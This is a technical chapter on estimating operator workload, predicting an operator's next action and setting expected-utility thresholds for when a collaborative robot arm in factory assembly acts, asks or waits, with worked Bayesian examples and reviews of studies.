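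Physiological estimates are slower still because software computes them over a period of time. Chen and colleagues averaged motion and force over 3 seconds and skin conductance over 15. *MultiPhysio-HRC* (Bussolan, Baraldo and colleagues, 2025) used 60-second windows for heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals. Thirty seconds after the work becomes too much for an operator, half the data in a 60-second window still comes from before that point. Such an estimate might help a machine set the pace for the next hour, but it comes too late to help the machine respond to the operator's next reach.

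### How a signal becomes a label

Most predictors learn from labelled examples. To label "reaching for a screw", an annotator usually watches video and marks when each reach begins and ends. Grand and colleagues found those boundaries too imprecise even with toy bricks, because people hesitated, made stray gestures and checked the instructions in between. So they had annotators mark only when the fingers touched a brick and when they finally let go of it.

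They report no figure for how well annotators agreed, so a factory should measure agreement on its own recordings. Raw percentages overstate agreement because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of video frames, and each labels 15% of the frames as reaching. They would agree on 74.5% by chance alone (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Agreement on timing matters too. If two people place the start of the same reach 200 milliseconds apart, a factory can't use their labels to tell whether a predictor is 400 or 600 milliseconds early.

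Machines can supply some labels themselves. *Gaze Prompts* defines the start of an arm movement as the first of three consecutive frames in which joint speed exceeds a threshold. Such a rule always labels the same data the same way, though someone still has to choose the threshold. At the pump station, a scale under the screw tray could detect each pick, and software could then label the preceding second as a reach.

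Annotators cannot reliably tell from video whether an operator is overloaded, so researchers usually ask the operator. The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), covers mental, physical and temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. People normally complete it from memory after a task, and it gives one score for several minutes of work, so one minute with a jammed cover gets the same label as four easy minutes in the same task. This makes it a weak ground truth for adapting a machine from moment to moment. Asking more often would interrupt the operator, and Buerkle and colleagues warn that constant requests could themselves raise workload.

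The alternatives also have problems. Chen and colleagues used pupil size as their reference, which is only a proxy. Xiong and colleagues compared their camera-based score with features of the heartbeat and found a significant association in seven of nine people. But they published only the p-values, not the direction or strength of the associations, so a higher score could have gone with a faster heart rate in one person and a slower one in another.

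Other researchers use task difficulty as the label. Sale, Stolar and colleagues filmed 72 people at a computer simulation with three levels of load (*Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, 2026). Participants opened their mouths more as the load rose, probably because one of the subtasks required more spoken answers. A classifier can score well on such data by recognising the task rather than the strain. A model trained on "easy" and "hard" pump variants might likewise learn only to tell the variants apart, which the order system can already do.

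### Estimating workload in robot-assisted assembly

Buerkle and colleagues tested physiological estimation on assembly work with a UR10 robot arm. Eighteen people aged 22 to 59 each did two assemblies. They did one by hand, from memory and as fast as they could. In the other, the robot delivered the parts in the right order. Participants wore an electroencephalogram (EEG) headset and a sensor for heart activity and breathing, and they filled in the NASA-TLX after each assembly.

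Brain signals differed between the two tasks in the expected direction, and heart rate was slightly higher during manual work for all but one participant. Breathing showed no clear pattern. Differences between people were far larger than differences between tasks. One participant's heart rate stayed between 48 and 57 beats per minute and another's between 108 and 117, so no single threshold could work for both.

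The questionnaire answers did not match the sensor readings as well as the researchers had expected. Eleven people rated the manual task as more demanding than the task with the robot, five rated the two about equally, and one found the robot task considerably harder. Some participants said the robot moved too fast or too slowly, and the resulting time pressure or frustration offset the effort it saved them.

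Buerkle and colleagues then replayed the recordings through trained classifiers and compared the predictions with the questionnaire scores every five seconds. They show results for two participants. Participant 10 had scored 98 for the manual task and 17 for the collaborative one, and brain and heart signals distinguished the tasks well. For Participant 15, who had scored 18 and 20, no sensor could distinguish the tasks. They conclude that these sensors could not predict perceived workload consistently across participants.

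A narrower score made up of mental demand, physical demand and effort worked better. With it, the system correctly classified all 41 five-second intervals for one person and all 31 for the other. This is weak evidence. The classifiers had trained on 80% of the available data, and the replay almost certainly included much of it. If the 41 intervals were only the remaining 20%, the full recording would have lasted 17 minutes, but the observation periods ranged from 36 to 154 seconds. The classifiers also had to distinguish only two tasks, and people moved differently in each. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) warns that muscle activity from a worker's movements easily disturbs EEG, so part of the difference in EEG signals may have come from muscles.

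### Tests on people the software has never met

An estimator for a factory should work for an operator on her first day. Researchers test this by training on everyone except one person, testing on that person, and repeating this for each participant. Bussolan and colleagues did so with data from laboratory tasks and from e-bike battery disassembly, done by hand and with a robot. Fifty-five people took part on the first day of the study, and 42 returned for the disassembly. Sale and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their webcam data. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, Shahriar (2025) ran it on three sets of wristband recordings covering stress, exercise, exams and cognitive load.

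| Work | Signals | Ordinary test split | People absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale and colleagues | Face and head movement | 85% accuracy | 43% (guessing: 33%) |
| Shahriar | Wristband | 89–98% accuracy | 71%, 63% and 50%, depending on the dataset |
| Bussolan and colleagues | Body sensors, EEG, voice | Not reported | F1 score of 0.30–0.41 on three classes |
| Chen and colleagues | Force, motion, skin conductance | Not reported | Rank correlation of 0.31 with pupil size |

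The drop is steep wherever both tests were run. In the webcam study, this may partly be because the one-minute windows overlapped by half, so a random split could put the same 30 seconds of video into both training and test data. The F1 score in the table combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. For three equally common classes, random guessing scores about 0.33, so the industrial results are close to chance.

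Even those results depend on some knowledge of the new person, because Bussolan and colleagues scaled each participant's data by that participant's own minimum and maximum, which nobody has for an operator who has just started. Heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals gave the smallest errors when the models estimated numerical scores, and Bussolan and colleagues conclude that these signals are the most informative. In the three-class test, however, the same signals did worst on stress and no better than voice or EEG on cognitive load.

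Laboratory stress is easier to detect. *Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification* (2025) reports 83% accuracy from heart signals, 75% from skin conductance and 69% from breathing on people not in the training data. An accelerometer reached 80%, so the way people moved may have largely revealed which test condition they were in.

Training the webcam model on the individual operator helps, but it requires more data from each person. With two one-minute windows per load level from the same person, the model reached about 50%. With eleven, it reached 73%, though individual results still ranged from 23% to 98%. A model trained only on each person's short warm-up session reached 37% in the main session, so a factory could not rely on a quick calibration before the shift.

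The most useful finding for a factory is that ordinary performance data (accuracy and reaction time) gave better predictions than face and head movement for people outside the training data, scoring 51% against 43%. Neither is good enough to let a machine change the work by itself. But for a hint that an operator is struggling, cycle times and rework from the machine log are a more sensible start than a camera on her face. They also avoid some of the legal limits on monitoring workers and inferring their emotions.

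### Applying the rule and planning for signal loss

The engineer starts from the adaptation, writes down how much warning it needs, and checks the signals from least to most intrusive until one gives enough warning. For the fetch, that is the screw count. The handover height needs no sensor, because the operator sets it herself. To adjust the pace for a tired operator, a "slower" key is probably the best input available, although it makes the interaction explicit. If a camera is necessary, the installer can limit what it records. Grand and colleagues, for example, filmed only hands and concealed tattoos and jewellery.

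Published accuracy figures mostly describe periods when the sensors worked. Shahriar, for example, kept only windows with valid data from every sensor. A controller must still choose an action when data are missing or invalid. The most dangerous mistake is to treat missing data as a negative answer, such as assuming that no hand is present because the software found none in the image.

The software used by Xiong and colleagues is a good model for handling a partial loss of sensing. When the view of the head was unreliable, it used the orientation of the upper body, and when the evidence was too weak, it assigned the operator's attention to no area. A controller also needs an "unknown" option, and each of its functions needs a planned response for when that option applies.

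| Function | Sign that the signal is lost | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the next housing | The screwdriver stops sending its regular status message, or the count jumps | The arm starts no new fetch, a lamp tells the operator to call for housings, and the call button keeps working |
| Adjusting speed to her distance | The latest image is too old, or tracking confidence is low | The arm behaves as if she were close and stops |
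| Suggesting a slower pace from a wristband | The contact is loose, or she has taken the band off | The pace stays as she last set it, and the suggestions stop |

The controller should check the age of each reading as well as its value, because a frozen camera image can look normal. When the signal returns, the arm should wait for the start of the next pump before it resumes automatic fetching. Otherwise an intermittent connection would switch automatic fetching on and off while she works.

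## Predicting the operator's next action

The screw count at the pump station predicts the operator's next action well because the work always follows the same order. At other stations, operators have more choice. An operator assembling a gearbox may take a shaft or a bearing next, so software must estimate which one she will take before a robot arm can bring the right tray forward. The estimate combines what people usually do at that stage with what she is doing at the moment.

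### Steps, goals and paths

Intention prediction can aim at any of three targets, and a method that works for one may be useless for another:

- The next step is a unit of work, such as fitting the bearing. Software can sometimes forecast it many seconds ahead, which gives an arm time to fetch something.
- The goal of a movement is the object or place that her hand is heading for. It shows only once she looks or moves, often less than a second before she arrives.
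- The path is where her hands, arms and head will be at each moment of the next second or two. An arm needs this to plan a route around her.

Software can get one of these right and another wrong. If an operator reaches for the shaft bin to move it out of her way, the software might correctly predict that she is reaching for the bin but wrongly predict that her next step involves a shaft.

The simplest path forecast assumes that the operator's hand will keep its present speed and direction. If the hand is moving at half a metre per second and stops right after the forecast, the forecast will be off by half a metre one second later. Knowing the operator's goal helps, but an uncertain goal can introduce another error. Suppose two bins are 60 cm apart and the operator is equally likely to reach for either. A model that minimises its average error will predict that the hand will be midway between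 them, 30 cm from each, where it will rarely be. A better model forecasts one path for each goal and assigns each a probability.

People also differ in the routes they take and the pace at which they work. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) models one person's movement paths and task times over repeated work cycles, then adapts both the schedule and the robot's motions to them. This suits a factory, where the same person repeats the same job, though the model has little data on that person in the first few cycles.

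### Task graphs

A task graph records which steps must come before others. An engineer lists the steps and draws an arrow from each one to the steps that depend on it. During the work, software tracks the completed steps, finds the remaining steps whose prerequisites are complete, and looks up how often operators chose each of them at the same point in earlier assemblies. If operators took the shaft in 60 of 100 assemblies and the bearing in 40, the software assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

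*AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations using multimodal ego/exo-centric data* (2026) describes a system that needed only one expert demonstration of taking a workstation apart to build a useful graph of the steps, although more demonstrations improved its recognition of actions. On a separate recording, its next-step recommendations were right 76% of the time in one test condition and 84% in the other, while it recognised the current action correctly 66% and 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been more accurate because the graph rules out some steps that the video model wrongly proposes. According to the paper, this is accurate enough for advising a worker, which requires less accuracy than moving a robot arm.

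If the software misses a completed step, every later forecast from the graph starts from the wrong place. A graph also helps less when people have more freedom. *TRAFA* (2026) presents a system that forecasts a user's motion to warn of an assembly error before it happens, in a task with a fixed order. *TanCRAFT* (2026) extends the idea to assembly in which people choose their own strategy, and describes anticipation there as substantially harder. People revise placements and pick up pieces without using them, so the piece someone is holding no longer shows what they will do next.

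### Combining cues with Bayes' rule

The graph's probabilities describe operators in general, and Bayes' rule updates them with evidence about this operator at this moment. Each possible goal starts with a prior, its probability before the new evidence. Each cue has a likelihood for each goal, which is the probability of observing that cue if the operator is pursuing that goal.

The operator will take a shaft (prior 0.6) or a bearing (0.4). She glances at the shaft bin. In past recordings, operators glanced there before 70% of shaft reaches and 20% of bearing reaches. Software multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

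- Shaft: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- Bearing: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- Probability of the shaft after the glance: 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.08) = 0.84

Then her hand starts to move towards the shaft bin. This movement has a likelihood of 0.8 if she wants the shaft and 0.3 if she wants the bearing. The result of the glance becomes the new starting point:

- Shaft: 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.672
- Bearing: 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048
- Probability of the shaft after both cues: 0.672 / (0.672 + 0.048) ≈ 0.93

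Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the cues are independent given the goal. When the operator wants a bearing, for instance, a glance at the shaft bin must not change the chance that her hand moves towards that bin. Hands tend to follow eyes, so the assumption rarely holds exactly. Suppose that after such a glance, her hand moves towards the shaft bin 90% of the time if she wants the shaft and 60% of the time if she wants the bearing. The correct probability that she wants the shaft is then 0.756 / (0.756 + 0.096), or about 0.89. Software that assumes independence reports 0.93, which implies 7 errors in 100 such reaches instead of the actual 11.

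A bigger error arises if the software treats every camera frame of a single glance as new evidence. After five frames, it has multiplied the odds by 3.5 five times and reports a probability of 0.999. The correct value is still 0.84, because the operator has looked at the bin only once.

Unusual choices are hard to predict with this method because their priors are low. If operators take a spacer at this point in only 2% of assemblies, two equally strong cues that point to the spacer raise its probability to 0.16. A choice that never occurs in the records would have a prior of zero, which no evidence could raise, so designers should give every possible choice at least a small prior.

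### Allowing for a change of goal

The calculation so far assumes that the operator's goal stays the same. A hidden Markov model instead treats her goal as a state that no sensor measures and that can change from one moment to the next. Before each new observation, the software moves a little probability from the most likely goal to the alternatives, in case she has changed her mind. Then it applies Bayes' rule as before.

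A Markov model, which allows the operator's goal to change, detects a change much faster than software that assumes a fixed goal. Suppose both update 30 times a second, and the Markov model allows a 1% chance of a new goal at each update. For one second, every frame favours the shaft over the bearing by 3.5 to 1. The operator then turns to the bearing, and every frame favours it by the same ratio. The fixed-goal software needs more than 30 frames to change its answer, while the Markov model needs four, or 0.13 seconds. However, four misleading frames can also change the Markov model's answer.

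A Markov model handles time poorly because the chance of moving to the next step doesn't depend on how long the operator has been on the current one. If driving a screw takes three seconds on average, the model gives about a 28% chance of finishing within the first second, although no one finishes that fast. A semi-Markov model stores a range of durations for each step, so the chance of a change stays near zero at first and rises towards the usual finishing time. It can therefore forecast both which step comes next and when. But if an operator works more slowly than the people in the recordings, or stops to answer a colleague, the model will move on to the next step while the operator is still on the old one.

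### Hierarchical Intention Tracking

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation to Dynamic Human* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) applied the Markov approach to a task with four pairs of wire connectors. A person aligned the pairs in any order, and a robot arm pushed the two halves of each pair together. The researchers added small random errors to the pushing position so that some pushes failed. When a push failed, the person had to take hold of the arm and guide it.

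The software tracked the person's wrist 30 times a second and estimated intentions at two linked levels. The lower level estimated whether the wrist was heading for one of the four connectors, the parts area or the robot. The upper level estimated whether the person was working independently or wanted to guide the arm. The software assumed that a wrist moves towards its goal at its recent speed, so a wrist moving at 0.6 metres per second should be 2 cm closer after each frame. Huang and colleagues entered the goal positions and other settings by hand. A new operator therefore needs no training session, but the software can only choose among the goals on its list.

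If the software inferred that the person wanted to guide the arm, the arm approached the person's wrist and the software began checking the inference. If it then estimated, for more than a second, a probability above 0.8 that the wrist was heading for a connector or the parts area, the arm went back to its own work. This happened when one participant reached for the robot thinking a push had failed, realised that it had not, and withdrew. It also happened when a participant's hand passed close to the gripper on its way to a connector.

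Ten people tried the system six times with this check and six times without it. Huang and colleagues report accuracies of 90.0% for the goal of the wrist, 87.8% for whether the person wanted to guide the arm, and 95.5% for the check. These are the percentages of video frames the system got right in a single trial that the researchers chose as an illustration, so the figures do not describe the whole study.

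Counts of events are more informative than frame-by-frame accuracy, which was close to 90% in the illustrated trial. Over both versions, the published averages imply that people guided the arm after a failed push about 194 times, and that the arm approached someone who did not want it, or no longer did, about 83 times. Roughly three in ten approaches were therefore wrong. The check shortened these wrong approaches but did not prevent them. In trials with at least one, people used 9 joules of effort with the check and 20 without it. They also finished in 178 seconds instead of 202, though that difference is smaller than the standard error of either average.

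The system was slow, averaging 167 seconds per trial. Trials averaged 64 seconds when people guided the arm throughout, and 103 seconds when the arm worked without any means of recovery, which left 1.84 failures per trial. The system also did little to forecast steps. It registered an alignment only after the most likely connector had stayed above a probability of 0.8 for two seconds, and it learned the order of work by following the person rather than predicting which connector would come next.

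### Neural sequence models

A neural sequence model learns cues and likelihoods from recordings, so an engineer doesn't have to choose them. One common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), keeps a numerical summary of what has happened so far. At each moment it updates the summary with new measurements and calculates a score for every possible action. A final calculation turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network so that the correct action receives a higher number. Transformers, a newer type, compare all the moments in a recording directly instead of compressing them into one running summary.

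Such networks can use cues that nobody programmed. In *Analysis of implicit robot control methods for joint task execution*, Guinot, Ando and colleagues (2023) had 20 people mime making rice cakes in pairs. One person pounded the dough while the other kneaded it and sometimes turned it over. In pairs that managed without speaking, the kneader's last cycle before a turn lasted 85% as long as usual, compared with 96% in pairs that had to talk. This change of rhythm comes a full cycle before the turn, which gives much more warning than a glance. But some kneaders kept a steady pace until the turn, and a network that relied on the change would miss their turns.

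A high score may also be for a different task from the one a factory needs. *Optimising human-robot collaborative teleoperation using adaptive fuzzy logic control and real-time motion* (2026) reports 91.4% accuracy for an LSTM that used muscle and motion signals in an experiment with 12 people. The participants were controlling a robot remotely, so the network classified movements they made to move it, which is explicit interaction.

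Results from realistic assembly are far lower. In *IMPACT*, Wen, Zaremski and colleagues (2026) recorded 13 people assembling and dismantling angle grinders with real tools, in any order the task graph allowed. Five experts took seven months to label the 112 trials. The best of the trained models predicted the next step correctly only 28% of the time. For each hand's next action, the model's average recall across action types was only 18%, even with five guesses. It was better at predicting which object the person would use (53%) than what they would do with it. Wen and colleagues found that beyond two or three steps, the number of valid sequences limits forecasts more than the choice of model does.

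The test set made even these forecasts easier, because it could include people whose other trials were used in training. When Wen and colleagues tested how well models recognized the current actions of people absent from the training data, one network's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for whole steps and from 57% to 23% for left-hand actions. Forecasts would probably also be less accurate for a new operator, with a larger drop for fine movements than for whole steps.

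### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which train on large collections of images and text, could make predictions without months of labelling. In *STEP*, Gramopadhye, Baskaran and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of actions, a picture of the table and a few examples, and had it infer what a person was building. They used recordings of 19 people who had steered two simulated robot arms to build eight structures out of wooden blocks, and no one worked with the system live.

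The model inferred the correct structure 74% of the time after people had completed 30% of their actions, 70% halfway through, 67% after 70% of the actions and 75% after 90%. Gramopadhye and colleagues attribute the dip to blocks hiding one another and to noise in the longer lists of actions. The scoring may also have inflated the early results, because any structure that was still possible counted as correct, and more structures are possible early on. Newer models did somewhat better on a subset of 45 recordings, where GPT-5.1 scored 73% and GPT-4o 62%.

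The system is too slow for live use. It took 148 seconds on average to infer the structure and plan the remaining actions, and by then the operator at the pump station would have fitted several covers. The plans also did not show when the model had inferred the wrong structure, because about 84% of the planned actions were executable either way.

Wen and colleagues found similar limits. Qwen3VL-8B, a small model not trained on the task, named the next step correctly 16% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered completed steps better than a specialised video network did, but it detected each step 19 seconds late on average, compared with the network's 8. Larger or faster models may narrow these gaps. A slow model could still supply the prior, which it can calculate before the operator moves. *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (Contreras, Chiou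 and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a combination but leaves its evaluation to future work.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images directly into robot movements. They usually produce no separate forecast of what the person will do, so an engineer has no probability to check or act on. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) partly addresses this with an extra output that predicts the position of the person's hand. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two robot models that had learned from 100 demonstrations to hand over tools and bolts. In ten runs with a person who had not appeared in the demonstrations, the model with broad earlier training completed a small chair every time, whether the person began with the seat or the back. The other model succeeded in only one of the two orders, although its training data contained both equally.

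Even the better model sometimes started a handover at the wrong time. It produced movements in blocks of 16, and some blocks in the training data began while the robot was waiting and ended after the handover had started, so the model learned to start some handovers when it should have waited. In a small test with a motionless partner, it started about seven handovers in five minutes. Adding a correction that favoured waiting cut this to zero but slowed the robot's average reaction from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds. In Xu and colleagues' later study, all 16 participants completed a longer assembly with the corrected model.

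| Method | Data it needs | With a new operator | With an unusual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task graph | Assembly constraints, a few recordings | The constraints hold, but the frequencies are other people's | Valid orders are no problem, but rework may not be in the graph |
| Bayesian goal inference | A prior and labelled examples of each cue | Her glances and reaches may mean something else | A low prior outweighs good evidence |
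| Hidden Markov model | The same, plus how often goals change | Same weakness, and she may switch goals more often | Rare changes of goal get little probability |
| Semi-Markov model | The same, plus the duration of each step | Forecasts come early or late if her pace differs | A pause can pass for the next step |
| Neural sequence model | Many labelled recordings | Accuracy can fall steeply | The model tends to forecast the common order |
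| Vision-language model | A task description and a few examples | Few live tests exist | The model may plan smoothly for the wrong product |

### How to read a reported accuracy

An accuracy figure means little without the lead time, as the shaft and bearing example shows. In this table, the software always names the more probable part, and the cues are independent. The times are illustrative, but the accuracies follow from the likelihoods above.

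| Evidence available | Time before she takes the part | Accuracy over all reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices only | Several seconds | 60% |
| Whether she glances at the shaft bin | 0.9 s | 74% |
| The glance and the direction of her hand | 0.4 s | 79% |

Accuracy rises as the time left shrinks. The arm in the earlier timing budget needs half a second to start moving, so it has to act on predictions that are 74% accurate. The 0.93 figure applies only when both cues point to the shaft, which happens in 36% of reaches. In the others, the cues conflict or point to the bearing, and the prediction is less certain.

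As with workload estimates, results apply to a new operator only if the model was tested on people whose data were not used to train it. Revesman and Greenstein's 1983 figure came from a simulated plant and is of historical interest.

The baseline for predicting an operator's next action is a program that always guesses the usual next step. A neural network with 84% accuracy could be excellent on a job whose steps can be done in many valid orders, but it would be worse than the baseline on a job with one fixed order, where the usual next step is nearly always correct. If a report omits this baseline, readers can't tell whether the model has learned anything about the operator.

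For a machine that moves, the test should also count missed cues and false alarms separately. *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction* (2026) does this. The robot correctly began to reach in 54 of 60 attempts to hand it something, and separate trials with unrelated movements measured how often it reached when it should not have. Because 60 attempts is a small sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%, assuming the attempts were independent.

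Finally, the software's probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 90% of the predictions given a probability of 90% come true. If the software gives a probability of 0.93 on 200 occasions, the operator should take the predicted part on about 186 of them. If she does so on only 160, or 80%, the software is overconfident. A neural network's scores add up to 1, like probabilities, but may still be uncalibrated. Calibration alone isn't enough, because software can be perfectly calibrated without using any information from the operator's eyes or hands. For example, if she takes the shaft on 60% of reaches, the software can simply give it a probability of 0.6 every time. A factory has to test calibration on its own operators and repeat the test, because they may change their habits once the machine responds to them.

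### When she departs from routine

A predictor is most valuable when the operator does something unusual, because a simple timer or step counter can handle the routine. Average accuracy, however, mostly measures performance on routine steps. Suppose an operator departs from the usual order in 50 of 1,000 steps. A program that always guesses the usual step scores 95% and misses all 50 departures. A model that predicts 20 of them correctly but gets 10 routine steps wrong scores 96%. The one-point gain doesn't show that the model caught 20 departures or that it missed the other 30.

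Wen and colleagues had networks label each moment of real work as normal, an anomaly or a recovery from one. One network was right 90% of the time for the left hand but scored zero on both anomalies and recoveries. No network they tested did much better on recoveries, which made up only about 2% of the recordings. A factory should therefore ask for a separate score on departures from routine and the number of cases it is based on. A score based on only a dozen cases is very weak evidence, and the team needs to record more, for example by including rework and trial runs with faulty parts.

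Operators will sometimes depart from the task in ways the designer did not list. Suppose an operator reaches for a dropped screw, a movement that is rare when fetching either part, with a likelihood of 0.02 if she wants the shaft and 0.01 if she wants the bearing. If these are the only two goals in the model, Bayes' rule divides all the probability between them, and the probability of the shaft rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Adding a third goal, "something else", prevents this. If it has a prior of 0.05 and the movement has a likelihood of 0.3 under it, its probability rises to about 0.50 and the shaft's falls to 0.38. The designer still has to decide how high a probability must be before the arm moves, but the software no longer treats a reach for a dropped screw as evidence that she wants the shaft.

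## Deciding when a prediction justifies acting

The operator at the gearbox station has glanced at the shaft bin, and the predicted probability that she will take a shaft next has risen to 0.84. The robot arm could bring the shaft tray forward now, ask her first, or stay still until she calls for a tray. Whether 0.84 is high enough to fetch the tray unasked depends on how much time a correct fetch saves and how much a wrong one wastes, so an engineer can't use the same threshold for every action.

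### Waiting, asking or acting

The usual method for deciding when to act on a prediction comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It chose by comparing the expected utility of each option, which is the value of the option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Mutlu, who later tested an anticipating robot arm, teaches this as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

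For the arm, seconds saved can serve as the measure of utility, with waiting for a command as the zero point. Suppose a correct early fetch saves 4 seconds. A wrong one costs 10, because the arm must take the tray back before it can bring the other. A question costs 1.5 seconds whatever the operator answers. If she says yes, the fetch still saves 4 seconds, and if she says no, the arm waits for a command. With *p* as the probability that the prediction is right, the expected gains are:

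- waiting: 0
- asking: 4*p* − 1.5
- acting: 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 10

The arm's best option is to wait when *p* is below 0.375, ask when *p* is between 0.375 and 0.85, and act when *p* is above 0.85.

| Probability | Asking | Acting, if a wrong fetch costs 10 s | Acting, if a wrong fetch costs 30 s | Best choice (10 s / 30 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.30 s | −5.80 s | −19.80 s | Wait / wait |
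| 0.60 | 0.90 s | −1.60 s | −9.60 s | Ask / ask |
| 0.84 | 1.86 s | 1.76 s | −1.44 s | Ask / ask |
| 0.93 | 2.22 s | 3.02 s | 1.62 s | Act / ask |
| 0.97 | 2.38 s | 3.58 s | 2.98 s | Act / act |

After the glance, the probability is 0.84 and the arm asks, though acting would save only a tenth of a second less on average. Once the operator's hand also moves towards the shaft bin, the probability rises to 0.93 and the arm acts. If a wrong fetch wastes 30 seconds, perhaps because the tray blocks her work until the arm has removed it, acting saves an average of 34*p* − 30 seconds. The upper threshold then rises to 0.95, so the arm asks even at 0.93. The lower threshold stays at 0.375, because asking never leads to a wrong fetch if she answers correctly.

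The upper threshold equals 1 minus the time lost to a question divided by the time lost to a wrong fetch. The 4-second saving doesn't affect it, because the operator gets the same saving if she says yes to a question. A larger saving therefore justifies asking more often, but not acting without asking. If a question takes more than about 2.9 seconds, asking is never the best option, and the arm should act above 0.71 and wait below it.

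The rule helps most when the predictor is mediocre. With the glance and hand cues from the earlier example, the more probable part is the right one in 79% of reaches. An arm that always fetched it would save about 1 second per reach. An arm following the rule would act on 62% of reaches, ask on the rest and save about 2 seconds. If a wrong fetch wasted 30 seconds, always fetching would lose more than 3 seconds per reach. The arm following the rule would then ask every time and still save 1.7 seconds.

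These results assume calibrated probabilities. If predictions given a probability of 0.93 come true only 80% of the time, acting on them saves 1.2 seconds instead of the expected 3, while asking would have saved 1.7.

### Costs that change during the shift

Horvitz pointed out that the thresholds should change with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants it before opening it. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which is a reason to lower the threshold. At the gearbox station, a mistimed tray disturbs the operator more while she is pressing in a bearing than while she is wiping her hands.

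The burden a question places on the operator can also change. In the example, the arm asks on 38% of reaches, and the tenth question in an hour may annoy the operator more than the first. An engineer should measure that burden over whole shifts, because a short demonstration will probably understate it.

LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is simpler, but it still implies a judgment about how bad a wrong action is. If a question takes 1.5 seconds and a supervisor sets the threshold for acting at 0.95, he is treating a wrong fetch as equivalent to 30 seconds of lost time. Calculating this figure is a useful check on a threshold that someone chose because it sounded cautious.

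The timing of an offer also matters. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut delayed its offers to match. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help. On a factory station, the controller should treat an unanswered question as a no.

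The arm can also wait for more evidence before deciding. Suppose it waits half a second after the glance to see where the operator's hand goes, which reduces the saving from a correct fetch to 3.5 seconds. In 72% of cases her hand moves towards the shaft bin, and the arm acts, with an expected gain of 2.6 seconds. In the other 28%, the probability falls to 0.6 and the arm asks, with an expected gain of 0.6 seconds. The average gain is 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.86 for asking immediately. The improvement is small, but the arm also asks in only 28% of these cases instead of all of them.

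*Probabilistic human action prediction and wait sensitive planning* extends the method to predict when the operator will need a part, as well as which part she will need. The software predicts a range of possible times for each step of an assembly and assigns a penalty to each length of wait. The robot then delivers parts so as to minimise the expected penalty.

### Why injury must stay out of the sum

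The rule works for time because seconds lost on one fetch can be made up on another, which isn't true of an injury. Suppose an engineer counted an injury as 100 hours of lost work and estimated its chance at one in a million per fetch. The expected loss would be 0.36 seconds, so a fetch expected to save 3 seconds would still seem worthwhile. By this calculation, a plant that made 4,000 such fetches every working day would come out ahead even though it injured someone about once a year.

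Nobody can verify a one-in-a-million estimate of injury risk from a few hundred trial runs, and the company benefits from the time saved while the operator suffers any injury. Protection from injury therefore has to be a constraint. Safety functions that don't rely on the prediction first determine which movements the arm may make and how fast, and the rule chooses only among those. If no permitted movement would bring the tray, the arm waits, even when the predicted probability is 0.99.

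In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) treat safety distance as part of the decision. They draw three circles around a person: one for normal work, a larger one for fully stretched arms and the largest for a fall. Staying outside the largest circle is safest but leaves the robot little room, so they want the robot to choose a circle according to the situation. They acknowledge that the smallest circle doesn't guarantee safety if the person stretches or falls unexpectedly. They tested the approach only in simulation. On a real station, choosing a smaller circle because a fall seemed unlikely would give the robot more room but put the operator at greater risk.

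### Going part of the way

A controller can also take a smaller action than a full fetch. One of Horvitz's principles is to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it displayed the most relevant week.

The arm can similarly move towards the shaft tray without grasping it. Suppose this saves 2.5 seconds if the prediction is right and loses 1 second if it is wrong, so its expected gain is 3.5*p* − 1. The partial move is then better than waiting when *p* is above 0.29, and better than asking whenever *p* is below 1. The full fetch becomes the best option at about 0.86. With these numbers the arm would never need to ask, so adding a reversible movement that loses little time when the prediction is wrong can help the operator more than improving the wording of a question.

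*Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016) describes a robot arm that collected ingredients for smoothies. Software used data from eye-tracking glasses to predict which of 12 fruits a person would order next. When its confidence reached 0.36, the software planned a movement. At 0.43 the arm began to move, and it went further as confidence rose, but it grasped the fruit only after the person had asked for it aloud. Thresholds this low would be too risky for fetching the fruit outright, but they can be reasonable for a partial movement because the arm has nothing to put back if the prediction is wrong.

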